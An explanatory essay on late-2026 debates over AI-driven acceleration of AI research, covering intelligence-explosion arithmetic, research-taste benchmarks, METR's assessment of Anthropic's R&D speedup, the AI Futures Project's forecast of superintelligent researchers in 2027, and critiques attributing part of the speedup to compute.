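Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed supply of chips, and its research output has just doubled. The next doubling will be harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Since research now goes twice as fast, the next doubling will take 70% as long as the last if it needs 1.4 times as much research, but 20% longer if it needs 2.4 times as much. An intelligence explosion at fixed compute is therefore possible only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before.

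If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take about ten months when each takes 70% as long as the one before, and six and a half years when each takes 120% as long. Growth in computing power would shorten the slower case, and limits on how good software can get would eventually end the doublings in both.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, splits the loop into three links. The first is how much extra research labor a more capable AI provides. The second is how much that labor adds to the total research effort, given that experiments also need compute. The third is how much the extra effort improves the next AI. Any one of these links could be too weak to keep the loop accelerating.

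Based on the evidence from Anthropic, Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. AI added a lot of research labor while its capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. He raised his estimate of the third link a little, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from improvements being easier to find than expected. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the speedup should raise their estimate of that link more. If AI labor didn't cause the speedup, research must have been more productive than they thought, unless hiring or experiment compute also grew faster.

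He changed his mind least about the second link, where compute for experiments could still become the bottleneck. Overall, he considers an explosion more likely than before but says "It could still go either way", and he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that one will happen.

Davidson and the forecasters had already disagreed about the third link in 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central estimate was that doubling all the research ever done would double the value of AI's research labor about four times. Davidson had estimated two doublings in 2022 but had since lowered his estimate to 1.2. If labor were the only input, each doubling would take about 60% as long as the previous one under Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, and 89% as long under Davidson's newer one. Both estimates imply an intelligence explosion, but only Kokotajlo and Lifland's could still imply one after a large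 correction for compute.

The disagreement comes from how they measure progress. Davidson mainly looked at how much less compute a newer algorithm needs to match an older one. Kokotajlo and Lifland also wanted to count abilities that older algorithms couldn't reach with any amount of compute. Their analogy was that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still not match the best chess programs. The point is fair but hard to quantify, and Larsen's objection that effective compute depends on the scale of the comparison applies here too.

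### Can better experiments make up for scarce compute?

If the supply of chips limits the pace of research, a company with a million AI researchers might only have more of them waiting to use its chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expected this limit to end any software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says the scenario's basic reply is that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. Kokotajlo and Lifland make a related argument against Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If running experiments took half of all research time and AI couldn't shorten that time, research could still go more than twice as fast by having AI choose much more informative experiments. In their survey, employees thought a company would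 progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had its best research taste rather than its median taste.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill directly on eight open-ended research tasks. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so better programming could not raise a model's score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with 2.3 times less experimental compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

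That is the best evidence so far that AI can get around a shortage of chips. But Sherburn found no acceleration when comparing final scores instead. Both results can hold if scores level off late in a run, because an AI can then save a lot of compute while finishing only slightly ahead. The tasks also allowed at most 40 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI, which is a tiny fraction of the compute in a company's main training run.

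Davidson says some algorithms may only show their value at larger scales. Small experiments wouldn't find those, however well chosen, so a company with a fixed supply of chips could run out of improvements early. He also points out that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against the view that extra labor barely helps, but not against the more moderate view that compute will cap progress at several times today's pace.

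### Work that is hard to score

AI may learn to make some of the most important research decisions much more slowly than it learns to code, because a computer can't check the answers. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (ronbodkin, 2026) builds this objection into a variant of the AI Futures Project's November model that separates two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a small experiment's result will hold up at full scale, which a company can test by running the larger experiment. The other is judging whether a better score means a better AI in real use, which takes longer to find out and is easier to get wrong.

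In the original model, taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. Bodkin keeps that rate for the first kind and cuts it to 0.5 for the second. This moves the model's date for TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, so the 20-month delay shows how sensitive the forecast is to that rate and doesn't predict the actual delay.

Some evidence supports treating the two kinds of taste differently. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' judgments about which of two AI safety research proposals was better with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better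 studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to choose better questions. TasteVal, where AI beat the experts, supplied the research question, so it tested the part of taste that the other two benchmarks suggest AI is better at.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for this problem. They gave a 30% chance that getting from SC to SAR would require new scientific ideas, perhaps because research is much harder to grade than code, and guessed that finding them would take people about five years. With the multiplier rising from 5 to 25, those five years of human work would take six months, only slightly longer than their central case. They reasoned that companies would already have solved similar problems to build an SC, because an SC has to write code that fits a scientist's vague intentions.

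Their delay is much shorter than Bodkin's because they treat the missing skill as a research problem that automated coders would help solve. In Bodkin's model, AI keeps learning the skill slowly even as other research speeds up. Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity* and argues that automating research isn't enough for superintelligence. According to Bodkin, Reed thinks that in most fields outside coding, AI will get the data it needs only when people use it throughout the economy. If that is true, a company could automate its own research and still have to wait for its customers to use its AI enough to produce that data.

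### Institutions and the physical world

Even a superintelligence would need factories, permits and people willing to use its work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect human and organizational change to limit the speed of societal change more than AI's abilities do. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but denies that any lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

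Much of this is compatible with Larsen's premise, because TED-AI and ASI are defined by cognitive tasks. A company could reach both before most hospitals or construction firms had changed how they work, so someone who expects slow economic change can still accept a one-year takeoff inside a data center.

*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) avoids this confusion by measuring takeoff in the physical world. Cotra asks how much progress fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each year after AI automates all their intellectual work, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. In her fast version, software improves itself for months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. In her slow version, AI must also automate chipmaking and the rest of its physical supply chain before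 progress takes off, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect automated science to speed up research only modestly.

Slow physical change could also delay superintelligence if software improvements run out and the loop needs new chips. Lifland adjusted the model toward faster progress because he thinks automating chip design and production could matter within a year. Kokotajlo has suggested that takeoff might be faster if AI took longer to automate research. Companies would have far more computing power by then, and the first methods to succeed would probably use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement.

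## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If Larsen is right about the feedback loop, AI companies should show early signs of it, improving their models faster because AI does part of the research. Until November 2026, the AI Futures Project's own checks suggested that this was happening much more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they trusted that method less. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. More data raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and in August the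 team put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

These totals mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction. In February, the team scored uplift, the extent to which AI speeds up work on AI, at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. This number mattered most for Larsen's argument, because benchmark scores can rise on schedule without any feedback loop.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

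METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the team's mind. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

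METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

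The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration could be an illusion.

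Anthropic's unreleased models are important to the result, and METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most employees got access. The unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate. With public models alone, one could argue that it did, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A single jump would be much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a year of faster progress.

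METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said it was substantially uncertain about this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

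Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says it also includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers must take that finding largely on trust too.

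Anthropic's estimates were similar. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. METR and Anthropic looked at the same records, so their agreement makes a gross misreading less likely but does not replace a check by someone else.

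### What a doubling implies

Lifland and colleagues base their estimate of a 1.7x speedup from AI alone on METR's figures. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold acceleration and the causes multiply together, AI's effect is 2^0.8, or about 1.74x. Taking 80% of the added pace instead gives 1.8x, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters much more. Under the first formula, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI effect of 1.2 to 2.4, and the estimate of 1.4 that includes other developers gives 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The low end of METR's range fits that forecast, but the central estimate is far above it.

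The team calculates that a speedup of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August the same team had put overall progress behind the scenario's pace, but both results can be right because they measure different things. However, METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, four months before the team scored uplift at 17% in February 2026. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly during 2026, or the February score was too low.

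Because progress also depends on compute, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the pace of progress. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner, so after several months the required increase in labor may be about tenfold.

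Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls. They chose an emoji to show how many times faster the newest model made them, and the result for October 2026 was about 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The match with Cotra's estimate gives some support to METR's conclusion, but both numbers could be too high.

### The November forecast

Five days after METR's report, Larsen and five colleagues forecast that SAR was likely in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. This was a big change for some of them. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder, an easier milestone than SAR, had been January 2030, and Halstead's had been January 2029. Lifland and colleagues say METR's report was the most important reason for the change. They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very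 unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

They compared several ways of estimating when SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
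| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The research taste method assumes that progress continues at its recent rate but gets no faster as AI takes over more of the work. It still gives a date in 2027 because the recent rate is already well above the historical one. The two dates in that row differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

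The team got the latest date by extrapolating employees' reports exponentially. Employees may exaggerate the benefit of AI, which would make the date too early, but the benefit could also grow faster than exponentially. The method based on the Epoch index extends a trend in which each extra point multiplies the research speedup by more than earlier points did. It gives December 2027 if the employees' reports are accurate, or July if AI provided no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speedup is new. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that software can keep improving itself without more chips.

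Most of the methods give 2027, but they rely on much of the same evidence. Several use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, and two can use the same employee reports. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual or METR has overestimated it, several of the dates will be too early.

The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the team's full model. The team simulated many futures and discarded those in which AI's speedup in November 2026 did not match METR's estimate. In most of the remaining futures, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The predicted date moved later when the team also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, because in most of the futures that reached 1.7 in November, the speedup had been below 1.2 in May and had grown faster.

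The team concludes from these results that companies urgently need to pause or substantially slow frontier development, because they are not on track to align a SAR.

### Why the model had given this less than 4%

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. A result this unlikely could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong.

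Filtering the simulations treats the measurement as correct, which a forecaster might not want to do. Suppose, using invented percentages, that METR would report roughly a doubling 60% of the time if AI's true effect were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were smaller. Someone who started with the model's 4% chance of a true effect that large should then raise it to only 20% (0.024 / 0.12). Someone who distrusted the model and started at 20% should end at 60%. How much METR's report should change a forecast therefore depends on how much the forecaster trusted the model beforehand.

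Lifland and colleagues think the problem is mostly with the model. They looked at changes to its parameters and structure but described the analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. Kokotajlo's August inputs included an estimate that AI made coding about twice as fast. This is hard to reconcile with METR's result, because a 1.7x speedup in overall progress requires researchers to do all their work more than four times as fast. If METR is right, either his estimate was much too low or AI helped with other parts of research far more than he thought.

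### Could compute explain more of the speedup?

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but changed his position in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

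In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the speed of progress doubled, that would leave a factor of 1.6 (2 / 1.24) for everything else, so AI could still be the main cause. For compute and AI to contribute equally, by a factor of 1.41 each, experiment compute would have to reach about three times its trend level, assuming its effect follows a power law. Tadepalli's claim that the two matter about equally therefore requires a large increase in compute, and nobody outside Anthropic can check whether one happened.

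The cause also affects how long faster progress can last. Better AI can produce the next improvement without a new data center, but the company can increase experiment compute faster than the trend for only a while before it has to buy more chips or take them from other uses.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI could have made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, the figure used in the earlier explainer. Under the same assumptions, making everyone seven times as fast is equivalent to having 49 (7²) times as many researchers, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. This implies that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI, a trade Tadepalli suspects few people there would accept.

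### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Tadepalli reports that when OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. By this answer, the newer AI is equivalent to having about 1.67 times as many people (1/0.6). The square root of that gives a labor speedup of about 1.3, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

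This comparison probably understates AI's contribution, because the alternative was an older AI model, GPT-5.2, whose own contribution was left out. It also concerns a different company. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is very large. Tadepalli suggests that people remember bursts of fast work and generalize from them, and that asking for a multiple encourages high answers. Someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

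According to Tadepalli, Google DeepMind's published results on automating its research also resemble OpenAI's more than METR's picture of Anthropic. Tadepalli considers DeepMind's recent progress a problem for the idea that AI assistance now decides which company leads. OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models to help with research, so Tadepalli expected them to stay ahead, but DeepMind's public models had largely caught up by November. Tadepalli acknowledges that the gap between internal models may still be wide. All three companies could be speeding up, so DeepMind's recovery is better evidence against one company's lead becoming permanent than against a general acceleration.

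### How much should the forecast change?

METR's findings bear more directly on SAR than on TED-AI because they concern progress toward automating AI research. Tadepalli argues that they provide no evidence about whether an automated researcher could quickly master other kinds of expert work. People who expect a shortage of data outside AI research to hold AI back at that step therefore have no reason to change their minds. Larsen and his colleagues can cite METR's report as a reason to expect takeoff to start earlier, but the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 also depends on their separate argument that takeoff will be fast.

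Mowshowitz largely accepts that argument but gives SAR a somewhat lower probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but also thinks that many who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace. A forecaster at 45% and one at 60% disagree about whether SAR is "likely" in 2027, but whether it arrives that year would do little to show which of them had judged the evidence better.
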